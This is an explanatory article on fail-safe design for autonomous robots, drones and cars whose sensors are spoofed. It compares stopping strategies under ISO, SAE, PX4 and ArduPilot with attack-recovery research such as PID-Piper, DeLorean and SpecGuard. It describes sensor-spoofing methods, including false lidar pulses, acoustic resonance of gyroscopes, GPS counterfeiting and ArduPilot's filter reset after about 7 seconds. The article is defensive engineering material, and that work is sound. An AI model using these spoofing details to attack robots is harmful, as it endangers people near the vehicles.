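# Fail-safe behaviour of autonomous robots when their sensors are spoofed

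## How robots use sensors, and what spoofing does to them

An autonomous robot is a machine that moves, or moves other things, without a person controlling each action. Common kinds include self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots and factory arms. All of them act on sensor readings, which an attacker can falsify without touching the robot's software. Engineers call this sensor spoofing, a term that covers physical signals aimed at the sensor, changes to the surroundings that mislead it, and false data substituted for its readings. An attacker can spoof some sensors with just a loudspeaker or a printed pattern.

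Designers have to decide in advance what a robot should do when its sensors are spoofed. Stopping is often right, but a robot that stops halfway across a road could be hit, and a drone cannot safely switch itself off in mid-air.

### From a reading to a movement

Delivery robots are a convenient example because they are small, slow and already on the streets. Egitto (2026) reported in *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington* that the company Avride had put at least one to work mapping part of Arlington County, Virginia. These robots have problems even without an attacker. McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that they too often do not understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

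Imagine one of them waiting at the kerb of a street 7 metres wide. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, so it needs about 4.7 seconds to get across. A car is 35 metres away and approaching at 30 kilometres per hour, which will bring it to the crossing in 4.2 seconds. The robot should wait. (The figures are illustrative, but nothing in them is unusual.)

Most autonomous vehicles turn sensor data into movement in much the same way. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers and describe one architecture common to self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. For example, the robot's lidar, a laser rangefinder that scans its surroundings, fires a pulse of light that bounces off the car and returns 0.23 microseconds later, which puts the car 35 metres away. Software collects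 thousands of such points, and a neural network labels one cluster of them as a car; this is object detection. Sensor fusion then merges the lidar's objects with those from the camera and the radar into one list. A tracker links the car's positions from frame to frame to calculate its speed, and a prediction module extends its path a few seconds ahead. The planner compares 4.2 seconds with 4.7 and chooses to wait. Finally, the controller turns that choice into a command to the wheels.

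A second stream of readings concerns the robot itself. From satellite navigation, motion sensors and the turning of its wheels, the robot keeps a running calculation of its own position, speed and attitude (the way it is tilted and facing). This is the state estimate. The usual tool for it is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the robot ought to be by now and then corrects the prediction part of the way towards each new reading:

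new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

In this simple case, the weight K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the sensor is assumed to be more reliable relative to the filter's prediction. Suppose the robot is standing still, the prediction is 10.0 metres along the pavement, the satellite reading is 10.8, and K is 0.25. The new estimate is 10.2, so one wrong reading shifts it by only 0.2 metres. If the same error persists and no other sensor contradicts it, the estimate will have moved 0.61 metres after five readings, about three quarters of the way to the false position. Zhang and colleagues write more generally that filters of this kind correct brief errors, but that sustained errors force a series of wrong decisions.

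The chain is also a loop, because each movement changes what the sensors measure next and the controller corrects again, hundreds of times a second in a drone. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find in *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, that this feedback can help or harm a spoofed robot. Flight controllers are immune to most false vibrations faster than about 5 cycles per second, because they treat them like gusts of wind. But a stabiliser that receives a false tilt will correct for it, and so tilt a machine that was level. Gyroscope errors are particularly troublesome because a gyroscope measures the rate of turning, and the software has to add up those rates to get a heading. A false turn of one degree per second puts the heading out by 30 degrees after half a minute, if nothing else corrects it.

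A false reading may lose its effect as the robot processes it, or it may cause larger errors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, emphasise the second possibility, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, with good reason, since researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in their tables against a robot that fuses several sensors. One of their cases shows both outcomes. Attackers struggle to use lidar spoofing to place a false object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where it would have to be to make a car brake hard at once. But a false moving vehicle farther away can have the same effect: the tracker accepts it, the prediction module projects that its path will meet the car's, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

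Some newer robots replace most of this modular chain with a single neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. Zhang and colleagues leave these robots out of their survey.

### The weak point of each sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a number. An attacker can imitate that quantity, for example by sending false laser pulses to a lidar. An attacker can also exploit a sensor's response to things it was never meant to measure, a weakness central to Xiao and colleagues' survey. For instance, a microphone will register a suitably varied laser beam as sound. The range, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs vary greatly between sensors.

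Satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS, work out position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground (CANSO, *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing*, 2026), so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits. According to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting error is seldom precise to better than a few metres, but a few metres can put a delivery robot on the road instead of the pavement.

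Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation through the movement of microscopic structures on a chip. Sound near a structure's natural frequency makes it resonate, and the chip then reports motion that is not happening. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack called *RockDrone* that disrupted a drone's control loop in this way, without any digital intrusion.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so well-timed false pulses can create a false object or hide a real one. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes them harder to imitate. Radar, which many cars use for automatic emergency braking, does a similar job with radio waves. An attacker who imitates its waveform can create a false object, hide a real one, or shift an object's apparent distance or angle.

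A sticker, a projected image or a strong light can make the neural network that processes a camera's images misread a sign or miss a vehicle. Stereo cameras judge depth by matching the same point in two slightly different views, so a repeating pattern can mislead them by offering several plausible matches. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer than they were to one commercial camera. In a driving test, half a second of this spoofing was enough to trigger emergency braking.

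In the street scene, the larger of those errors would make the car at 35 metres appear to be at 55, assuming that the error holds at that range and that the camera's estimate prevails. Even with every module after the camera working correctly, the planner would calculate that the car will arrive in 6.6 seconds. Since the crossing takes 4.7 seconds, it would send the robot into the road.

Touch sensors often detect contact through small changes in electric charge, which electromagnetic interference can also produce without any contact. Xiao and colleagues describe touchscreens on which a signal injected through the power cable created false touches. Robot skins that use the same principle may share the weakness, but this is an inference from the physics.

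### Faults, jamming and spoofing

Sensors also fail by themselves, for example when a solder joint cracks or mud covers a lens. Engineers have long experience with such random faults. They can estimate how often one will occur, and they can fit a second sensor on the reasonable assumption that both will rarely fail in the same minute. Random faults are also unrelated to what the robot is doing. If a robot misjudges a distance once in a thousand crossings, the road will be empty on many of those occasions.

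Jamming deliberately drowns out a sensor's signal so that the sensor reports nothing useful. It is comparatively easy to notice. In satellite navigation, according to briefings from the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO, 2026), jamming prevents a receiver from locking onto the satellites, while spoofing causes it to calculate a wrong position and give false guidance. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), rates spoofing as the greater risk. Pilots usually see the effects of jamming at once and can switch to another means of navigation. Spoofing takes longer to recognise, and the aircraft follows the false guidance in the meantime.

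EASA points out that crews have no specific alert to distinguish jamming from spoofing, and that some side effects of jamming look like spoofing and vice versa. It also gives an example of how a false position can affect other systems on an aircraft. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map and instructs the crew to pull up if the ground is too close. Corrupted satellite data have triggered that instruction during cruise, and in some cases it led crews into hazardous steep climbs that they had not coordinated with anyone.

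Spoofing is the hard case for two reasons. The first is that the false reading looks healthy. Xiao and colleagues define it as producing "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements", and ordinary safety checks look for measurements that are missing or of poor quality. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual of a widely used open-source drone autopilot, shows what this means in practice. A hovering drone declares its position lost if no usable position or speed data have arrived for a set time, or if its own estimate of the error exceeds a threshold. A good counterfeit signal arrives on time and need not raise the estimated error, so neither condition is met. (PX4's version 1.18 adds a check for diverging satellite positions, which is a step towards catching a lie as opposed to a silence.)

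The other reason is that an attacker chooses when to spoof the sensor and what false reading to give it. The attacker can ignore the thousand crossings when the road is empty, wait until a car is 35 metres away, and add just enough distance to the reading that the planner starts the crossing. Engineers can't predict how often this will happen from failure rates they measured on equipment that wasn't being spoofed.

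### What counts as safe

Safety engineers plan for failure by choosing a condition that the machine should end up in, called the safe state. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), a glossary for automated driving, takes its definition from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It defines a safe state as the operating mode, in case of a failure, that carries no unreasonable level of risk. A vehicle does not have to be stationary to meet this definition. The definition applies when something has failed, but a spoofed sensor may be working normally.

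A machine is fail-safe if it is designed to enter a safe state when something fails. For example, when a factory arm loses power, brakes clamp its joints and hold it in place. Lost production is usually the only harm, unless the arm is holding something dangerous or pressing against someone.

Whether the delivery robot can safely stop depends on where it is when the failure occurs. On the pavement, the worst result of stopping is a late delivery and an annoyed pedestrian. If the robot is 2 metres into the street, stopping leaves it in front of the car. To reach safety it has to keep working for another 3.3 seconds if it continues, or 1.3 seconds if it backs up, and during that time it needs a rough estimate of where the kerb and the traffic are. Engineers call a machine fail-operational if it is designed to keep working, perhaps with reduced performance, after something has failed. A self-driving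 car that loses a component on a motorway needs this ability to reach the hard shoulder, and the delivery robot needs it for a few seconds to get out of the street.

A quadcopter needs active control until it lands. It stays up only because its controller keeps adjusting four motors, so switching them off in flight is not safe. Cleanflight, an open-source flight controller, includes a failsafe procedure called "Drop" that turns off the motors, which its manual describes as "crash the craft". *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) used real impacts to show how dangerous an uncontrolled crash can be. The paper proposed a simple mechanical device that ends the flight with "a definite landing", which limits the harm but doesn't make the spot underneath any safer.

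PX4's milder failsafe actions are hovering in place, returning to the take-off point and landing, but these also depend on sensors. When a drone flying autonomously loses its position, PX4 first tries to return, which requires a valid global position. Without one, it tries to land, which requires at least a local position. With no position at all, it descends. This order makes sense when the receiver has broken, but a drone with a spoofed receiver still has a position that counts as valid, so it could try to return and fly to the wrong place.

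In *Tutorial*, a course for engineers on securing robotic vehicles, Dash and Pattabiraman (2025) criticize all the customary protections. They argue that an attack can compromise the spare sensors along with the main ones, that fault-tolerant control methods cope with noise and breakage but not with an adversary, and that a drone that lands in response to an attack may come down somewhere worse. Engineers have given three answers to the question of what the robot should do. The oldest is that it should go to a safe state and stay there once it cannot trust its readings. The second, which Dash and Pattabiraman prefer, is to recover and carry on by replacing or discounting the corrupted readings so that the robot stays under control. The third is to build the robot from the start with separate sensing and firm limits on its movement, so that no single attacker can fool it into doing serious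 harm.

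## The case for stopping when the readings cannot be trusted

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with what a machine does when part of it fails. Engineers in this field usually design the machine to stop. They developed this approach for broken parts, but most of the reasons for it also apply to spoofed sensors.

The best of these reasons is that stopping doesn't require a diagnosis. Suppose the delivery robot is on the pavement, and its camera puts a car at 55 metres while its lidar puts the same car at 35. The robot has to work out which sensor is wrong if it is to carry on as normal, but it only has to detect the disagreement to stop. The stop works equally well whether the cause is a dirty lens or an attacker's printed pattern, and a new way of fooling the camera doesn't disable the brakes.

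ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) is the international standard for the stopping manoeuvres of automated cars. It covers how a car should stop but not how it should detect that it needs to, because many events can make a stop necessary and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A manufacturer can therefore design the stop without a complete list of faults or attacks. The car still needs to detect that something is wrong, but it can stop on a much vaguer warning than it would need to repair the problem.

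A stop is also easy to verify. The ISO standard includes test procedures for the two simplest stopping manoeuvres, and a manufacturer can repeat them on a test track until it knows how far the car travels and how straight it stays. No comparable test could show that a car will identify every attack on its sensors, because researchers keep inventing new attacks.

### Cutting the power or keeping it

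Factory machines are the simplest case. The international standard for their electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains how they apply to that company's robot arms:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt, and the power stays on.

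A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, which is an advantage when nobody knows what else is wrong. But Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls it an uncontrolled stop, because a heavy machine can keep moving after it loses power. *Definitions*, part of the company's product documentation, tells operators to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped.

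In a category 1 stop the motors brake the arm, so it usually halts sooner and on a more predictable path than in a category 0 stop, where it coasts. Braking with the motors requires correct readings of the arm's joint positions for a little longer. Category 1 is therefore the better choice if an engineer suspects the camera, but category 0 may be safer if the engineer suspects a joint sensor.

Category 2 suits a short pause, but it leaves a controller acting on false data able to move the arm again. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, from a motor manual, quotes the electrical standard's requirement that an emergency stop be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, which rules out category 2. The stop must also override all other functions in all modes, so a planner working from false data cannot cancel it.

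*Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5 industrial robot controller, describes devices that sense a person's presence and connect to dedicated safety inputs. A signal on one of those inputs triggers a category 0 or 1 stop without anyone pressing a button.

### Where an automated car should stop

A factory arm has a fixed base and no traffic around it, so it can usually stop wherever it is, but an automated car has to choose where to stop. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over and bring it to that condition, while a Level 4 car must be able to reach it by itself.

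Under J3016, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, leaving the active lanes before it stops, or returning to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. If the failure has completely disabled the driving system, a separate function in the vehicle can still bring the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count the result as a minimal risk condition.

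ISO calls the movement that brings the car to a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, and divides these manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The simplest is the straight stop. An in-lane stop adds enough steering to follow the lane. In each case the car should make the safest stop it can, rather than simply brake as hard as possible. It may break traffic rules if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal automatically, so a spoofed car won't resume its trip just because the attacker pauses.

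The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives two examples of sensor faults. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. The difference is reasonable because the shuttle has lost its view of the road ahead and other traffic around it is probably slow enough to avoid it, while a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is much more dangerous.

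The difficult case is a fast-moving car that has lost the sensors it needs to reach the shoulder. In a 2022 commentary for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith gives the example of a car that hits a deer, loses critical sensors, and can no longer tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, and Smith calls this the attainable minimal risk condition. The expected minimal risk condition is the best that a fully working driving system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. Here that would be stopping on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed, even if the failure is forgivable. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both definitions.

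Smith worries that without this distinction the standard becomes circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, any system that can stop at all qualifies as Level 4. His argument applies to spoofing, which doesn't damage the wheels, the engine or the road. A spoofed car that stops in a live lane may have taken the best option it had, but its designers shouldn't record that as a success.

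Regulators have not settled the point. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, the regulations refer to a "mitigated" risk condition, a weaker term than "minimal". SAE International's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment on the draft two months earlier, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place, and that the text did not define an unsafe place.

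The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) partly addresses the problem of a vehicle stopping in a bad place. It allows an on-board or remote operator to request that a stationary automated vehicle move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 kilometres per hour, using whichever of its systems still work.

### Hover, land or return home

A drone cannot stop and wait indefinitely, so its makers program a series of escalating responses instead of a single stop. The developers of PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, publish these responses in detail.

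ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a check that uses an extended Kalman filter to compare the sensors with one another. The filter produces scores for compass, position and velocity, where 0 means the estimate is very trustworthy and 1 means it is very untrustworthy. If the GPS position suddenly jumps but the accelerometers register no matching acceleration, the position score rises. The failsafe triggers when any two scores stay above a threshold (0.8 in ArduPilot's example) for one second.

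The drone's response depends on its flight mode. A drone in a manual mode that doesn't need GPS keeps flying, but the pilot cannot switch it to an autonomous mode until the problem clears. A drone already in an autonomous mode lands by default, though a pilot can still steer it by tilting it on the way down. The owner can instead set it to hold its altitude or only report the problem.

ArduPilot's documentation includes the log of an incident in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, caused a drone's GPS to report inaccurate positions and velocities. The position and velocity scores both passed 0.8, and the drone soon switched to landing. The incident illustrates the functional-safety argument because the software had no information about the tower and did not need any to respond.

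Another option is to return home. With ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing GPS, then heads home using its remaining sensors and its last wind estimate. It continues home even if GPS recovers, and lands if it has not arrived within a set time. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a guide for pilots last updated in August 2026, gives 10 to 30 seconds as the realistic limit for this kind of flight. At 10 metres per second, a drone would cover only 100 to 300 metres in that time.

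When a failsafe triggers, PX4 usually has the drone hover, or circle if it is a fixed-wing aircraft, for a set number of seconds so that a pilot can notice and take over. The drone then takes the action that its owner has configured for the problem. In increasing order of severity, the main actions are to hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which can include releasing a parachute. When two failsafes trigger together, the drone takes the more severe action. For example, if one is set to return and the other to land, the drone lands.

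PX4 responds to a lost position estimate with its sequence of return, land and descend. A fixed-wing aircraft that reaches the last step circles at a constant bank angle for a while before descending, in case it regains its position estimate.

PX4's newer satellite check is more relevant to spoofing. By default, it triggers when the positions from two receivers differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically for 2 seconds in flight, but it only issues a warning. To get an automatic return or landing, the owner has to specify that the drone needs two receivers and select the action. Landing seems better, since a return would follow the disputed position. Even for ordinary GPS loss, DJI, a large drone manufacturer, advises against pressing the return button, according to DroneXL.

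PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes an experimental mode that lets a drone with other position or speed sensors drop unreliable satellite data and continue its mission.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

As its readings become less reliable, a robot can gradually slow down until it can stop within the distance it still measures reliably. Its stopping distance depends on its speed v, the reaction time t before the brakes take effect, and the braking deceleration a.

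stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Suppose the delivery robot is travelling along an empty cycle path at 5 metres per second. It takes 0.5 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. It covers 2.5 metres before the brakes take effect and another 5 metres while braking, so it needs 7.5 metres to stop.

Now suppose its lidar becomes doubtful and only a short-range sensor, good to 3 metres, remains trustworthy. Setting the stopping distance d to 3 metres and solving for the speed gives:

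v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t) = 2.5 × (√(0.25 + 2.4) − 0.5) ≈ 2.8 metres per second

The robot can continue at a little over half its original speed after losing 60% of its trusted range, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With 1 metre of trusted range, its speed limit would be 1.3 metres per second, and with none it would be zero, so the robot would have to stop.

Existing rules already allow vehicles to slow down when something fails. J3016 describes a Level 3 car with a failed radar that slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while it asks a person to take over. It also lets a Level 4 car limit its speed on the way to a minimal risk condition, in a limp-home mode. The European regulation lists a lower maximum speed among the permitted responses to failures and bad conditions. PX4 uses the braking distance, v²/2a, to calculate how far inside a forbidden boundary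 a multicopter should begin to react, and recommends a larger margin to allow for tailwinds and uncertainty about position.

The rule works best when the trusted range shrinks gradually. If it drops from 7.5 metres to 3 while the robot is moving at 5 metres per second, the robot cannot slow down in time. It would hit an obstacle just beyond the 3 metres at about 4.7 metres per second, because it would travel 2.5 of those metres before it began to brake. The robot may have checked that stretch of path a moment earlier, but an attacker could have falsified that reading too. The cautious solution is to base the normal speed on the range that would still be trusted if the best sensor were lost. In this example the robot would never exceed 2.8 metres per second, and every delivery would take longer.

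Moving traffic is a harder problem. The robot needs about 1.6 seconds to stop from 2.8 metres per second, and a car approaching at 30 kilometres per hour covers nearly 14 metres in that time. The 3-metre limit that keeps the robot from running into a parked bicycle therefore doesn't prevent a car from hitting it.

Stopping does not require the robot to work out which sensors are spoofed, but slowing down partly does. To keep moving at 2.8 metres per second, the robot has to know that the short-range sensor can be trusted. If it cannot tell which sensors to trust, it has no reliable range to put into the formula.

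### What has to be true for stopping to work

The argument assumes that the robot has a safe state to enter. The delivery robot can stop safely on the pavement but not halfway across the street. A drone may also land some way from where it began its descent. DroneXL notes that a DJI drone without satellite or visual positioning drifts at the speed of the wind. Descending from 30 metres at 1 metre per second in a wind of 5 metres per second, it would land 150 metres away if no pilot corrected the drift.

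The machine must also be able to reach the safe state without the doubtful sensor. The stops described above differ greatly in how much sensing they require, and the ones that end in a better place generally require more.

| Response | What the machine still has to sense |
|---|---|
| Arm: category 0 stop | Nothing |
| Arm: category 1 stop | Its joint positions |
| Car: straight stop | Its own motion and the road ahead |
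| Car: in-lane stop | The same, plus the lane |
| Car: shoulder stop | The same, plus a clear path to the shoulder |
| Drone: descend | Its tilt and rate of descent |
| Drone: land under PX4 | The same, plus its local position |
| Drone: return under PX4 | The same, plus its global position |

Designers can use this ordering to choose a response. The robot should make the best stop that does not depend on the suspect sensor. A drone with a suspect satellite receiver should therefore not attempt an ordinary return, but it can still land if a camera or another sensor supplies its local position.

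A method designed to handle sensor faults can make a drone accept spoofed readings. ArduPilot's filter, for example, rejects GPS readings that differ too much from its own prediction, but if the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about 7 seconds, it resets its estimate to the GPS position. This is useful when the inertial sensors have drifted and the GPS is right. But if the GPS is being spoofed, the filter accepts the false position unless the failsafe has already begun to land the drone.

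Finally, stops have to be rare. ArduPilot lets the owner set the threshold that triggers its failsafe. According to its documentation, a setting between 0.8 and 1.0 makes false alarms less likely but lets a drone with a bad position estimate fly farther before it lands. At 0.6, the failsafe reacts sooner but might land a healthy drone in the middle of an aggressive manoeuvre. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* for ground vehicles has the same setting but stops the vehicle completely instead of landing it. A low threshold can halt the vehicle unnecessarily during hard turns or on rough ground.

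A needless stop on an empty pavement delays the robot by a few minutes. If the robot follows ISO's rule for cars and does not resume automatically, someone has to check and restart it each time. A company with hundreds of robots will be tempted to raise the threshold for stopping until staff are no longer called out. A robot that stops easily would also help attackers whose aim is to stop it.

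## The case for recovering and carrying on

Some researchers think a robot should keep working through an attack instead of stopping. The most persistent advocates are Pritam Dash and Karthik Pattabiraman of the University of British Columbia, whose group developed three of the four methods described below. They call the approach attack recovery, and ideally the robot still finishes its job.

### Why landing may not be enough

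Much of the early research on sensor attacks stopped at detecting them. In the 2022 talk abstract *Detection Is Not Enough*, Dash objected that an alarm doesn't prevent a crash, and that nobody had settled how a robot should respond to an alarm. Dash, Chen and colleagues also reject landing, the obvious response, writing in slides with the same title that "Failsafe is not enough either".

In their 2025 course, Dash and Pattabiraman reject spare sensors and fault-tolerant control as well as failsafes, and the research papers give more detailed reasons. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) explains how an attacker can defeat spare sensors. If a drone has three gyroscopes, an attacker can defeat a majority vote by corrupting two of them, or shift an average by corrupting just one.

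Fault-tolerant control fails for a different reason. Most drones use a PID controller (short for proportional, integral, derivative), which calculates each command from the error, meaning the gap between the target and what the sensors report:

command = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

Feedback control works well against wind. A gust tilts the drone, the controller tilts it back, and the error disappears. During an attack, the correction doesn't remove the error because the attacker keeps supplying it, so the controller keeps correcting. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on a real quadcopter, a 3DR Solo, by feeding it a false roll rate of 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees per second). The controller corrected for a roll that wasn't happening, and the drone turned over and crashed.

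A drone that lands as a failsafe may come down in a bad place, and *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) adds that the attacker may capture it.

Choi and colleagues point out that a failsafe can't prevent a crash if it relies on sensors that an attack has corrupted. A drone with false readings from all its gyroscopes therefore needs some form of recovery just to land safely.

### Software sensors

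Choi and colleagues built a software backup for each physical sensor. The backup predicts what the sensor should be reporting, based on a mathematical model of the vehicle:

next state = A × state + B × target

predicted output = C × state + D × target

For a quadcopter, the state is a list of 12 numbers that describe its position, attitude, speed and rate of turning. The target is what the autopilot is trying to achieve. A, B, C and D are tables of constants, which engineers obtain by recording normal flights and finding the values that best reproduce them. The method then works as follows:

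1. The software predicts the vehicle's next state and converts it into sensor readings. For example, it converts the predicted altitude into an air pressure for the barometer.
2. It compares each prediction with the real reading. The difference is called the residual.
3. It adds up the residuals over a short window, which is 0.575 seconds on the 3DR Solo.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the controller receives the predicted reading instead of the real one.
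5. When the total has stayed below a lower threshold for long enough, the controller returns to the real sensor.

In normal flight, the software resets its predictions to match the real sensors at the start of each window, which keeps small errors in the model from building up. It also estimates the wind from the average error in the last window. During recovery, the resets stop because the real sensor is no longer trustworthy, so the errors build up.

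The researchers tested six vehicles, including two real ones, the 3DR Solo and a small rover. They simulated the attacks with firmware code that altered the sensor readings. The 3DR Solo recovered from all six combinations of GPS, barometer and gyroscope attacks tested. When every gyroscope was under attack, recovery lasted only about 3 seconds, but it lasted longer once the researchers added information from the accelerometers and magnetometers.

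In light or moderate wind, recovery lasted at least 10 seconds, but the time fell sharply in winds above 20 miles per hour. The software lengthened each cycle of the main control loop by at most 8.8% and enlarged the firmware by at most 1.3%. For comparison, the researchers tried majority voting among three gyroscopes, which failed when two were under attack.

### A second controller

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the controller's commands instead of the sensor readings. A neural network runs beside the ordinary PID controller and calculates its own command. The network is a feed-forward controller, so it calculates in advance the command that should bring the vehicle to its target, while the PID controller corrects errors after they occur.

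The network learned from 30 recorded missions. It uses 24 measurements and settings and relates present readings to past ones, so a sudden false reading has less influence on its command. A large disagreement between the network and the other controller indicates an attack, and the network then takes over.

Dash and colleagues tested PID-Piper on six vehicles, three of them real. In their slides, they report that it completed 83% of missions under attack and never crashed. Software sensors completed 13% and crashed or stalled in 37%. PID-Piper increased processor use by about 7% and energy use by about 0.9%.

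That 13% does not necessarily contradict Choi and colleagues' results, because the two groups defined success differently. Choi and colleagues wanted the vehicle to stay close to its expected state for a short time, for example within 3 metres for 10 seconds. Dash and colleagues required it to finish within 10 metres of its destination. A vehicle using a software sensor can avoid crashing for 10 seconds and still finish more than 10 metres from its destination.

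Dash and colleagues also flew missions without any attack to test the effect of false alarms. Software sensors took over needlessly in 20% of these missions, and half of those missions then failed. PID-Piper took over needlessly in 10% but completed all of them. A needless recovery can therefore do more harm than a needless stop on a pavement.

### Finding the attacked sensors

PID-Piper could not handle attacks on several sensors at once. Other researchers' methods could, by ignoring all the sensors during an attack and predicting the vehicle's movements from earlier data, but this discards accurate readings from sensors that were not attacked. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tried one of these methods on a drone with false GPS and accelerometer readings. The drone should have climbed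 to 10 metres but reached 18, because it had no current reading of its altitude. It later landed 15 metres from its destination.

Their alternative, DeLorean, identifies the attacked sensors and replaces only those. (They published the final version in 2024.) It needs a separate attack detector to raise the alarm, and works in five steps:

1. Before any alarm, it records the vehicle's state in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
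2. When an alarm sounds, it discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and keeps the one before.
3. It checks how abruptly each part of the state has been changing. If the changes exceed their normal limit in two successive comparisons, it treats the corresponding sensor as compromised. The limit is the median change in normal missions plus three standard deviations.
4. Starting from the last trusted state, it uses a model of the vehicle and the commands sent since then to calculate where the vehicle should be now.
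5. It combines these calculated values with live readings from the remaining sensors, and passes the result to a recovery controller.

DeLorean's windows are long because a gradual GPS attack could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. With a shorter window, DeLorean might store corrupted data as trusted.

Dash and colleagues compared four methods on simulated vehicles, attacking between one and five types of sensor. The results show the percentage of missions completed:

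| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

DeLorean's advantage disappears in the last row because it has no good sensors left. When only one type of sensor was under attack, DeLorean lengthened the mission by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the method that ignores all sensors.

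On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack and 80% with all five. None of the vehicles crashed, and those that missed their destination were off by an average of 15.6 metres. DeLorean used an extra 5.5% to 9.2% of processor time, and recovery used an extra 14% to 22% of battery power.

In simulation, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases. The tests assumed that each mission began without an attack and had no obstacles in its path.

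### Keeping to the rules of the mission

A drone can avoid crashing and still fly somewhere dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman gave a simulated drone an earlier recovery method and a minimum altitude of 25 metres, then attacked its gyroscopes. The method prevented a crash, but the drone flew on at 15 metres, where it might have hit a building or a tree.

SpecGuard is a neural network that learns to fly the vehicle without breaking 12 rules taken from existing autopilots. The researchers wrote the rules in a formal language that can express conditions over time. For example, one rule requires the vehicle always to stay more than 5 metres from obstacles, and another requires it to reach each waypoint within a set period.

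SpecGuard learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. A simple reward of 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it gives no warning that the vehicle is getting close to a limit, so SpecGuard uses a gradual one. For the rule about staying near the planned path, the reward is:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the distance from the path, a is the maximum distance allowed, and k controls how quickly the reward falls. With a limit of 10 metres and k set to 1 for illustration, the reward is 0.99 at 5 metres, 0.73 at 9 metres and zero beyond 10 metres. The reward therefore encourages the drone to turn back before it exceeds the limit.

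SpecGuard's network trains first without attacks, then against a second program that earns rewards by making it fail. A spoofed GPS position can be wrong by up to 50 metres in any direction, and training for every possible error on every sensor would take too much computation. SpecGuard therefore uses DeLorean's method of rebuilding the vehicle's state to reduce these errors, so the network only has to learn to handle the remaining ones.

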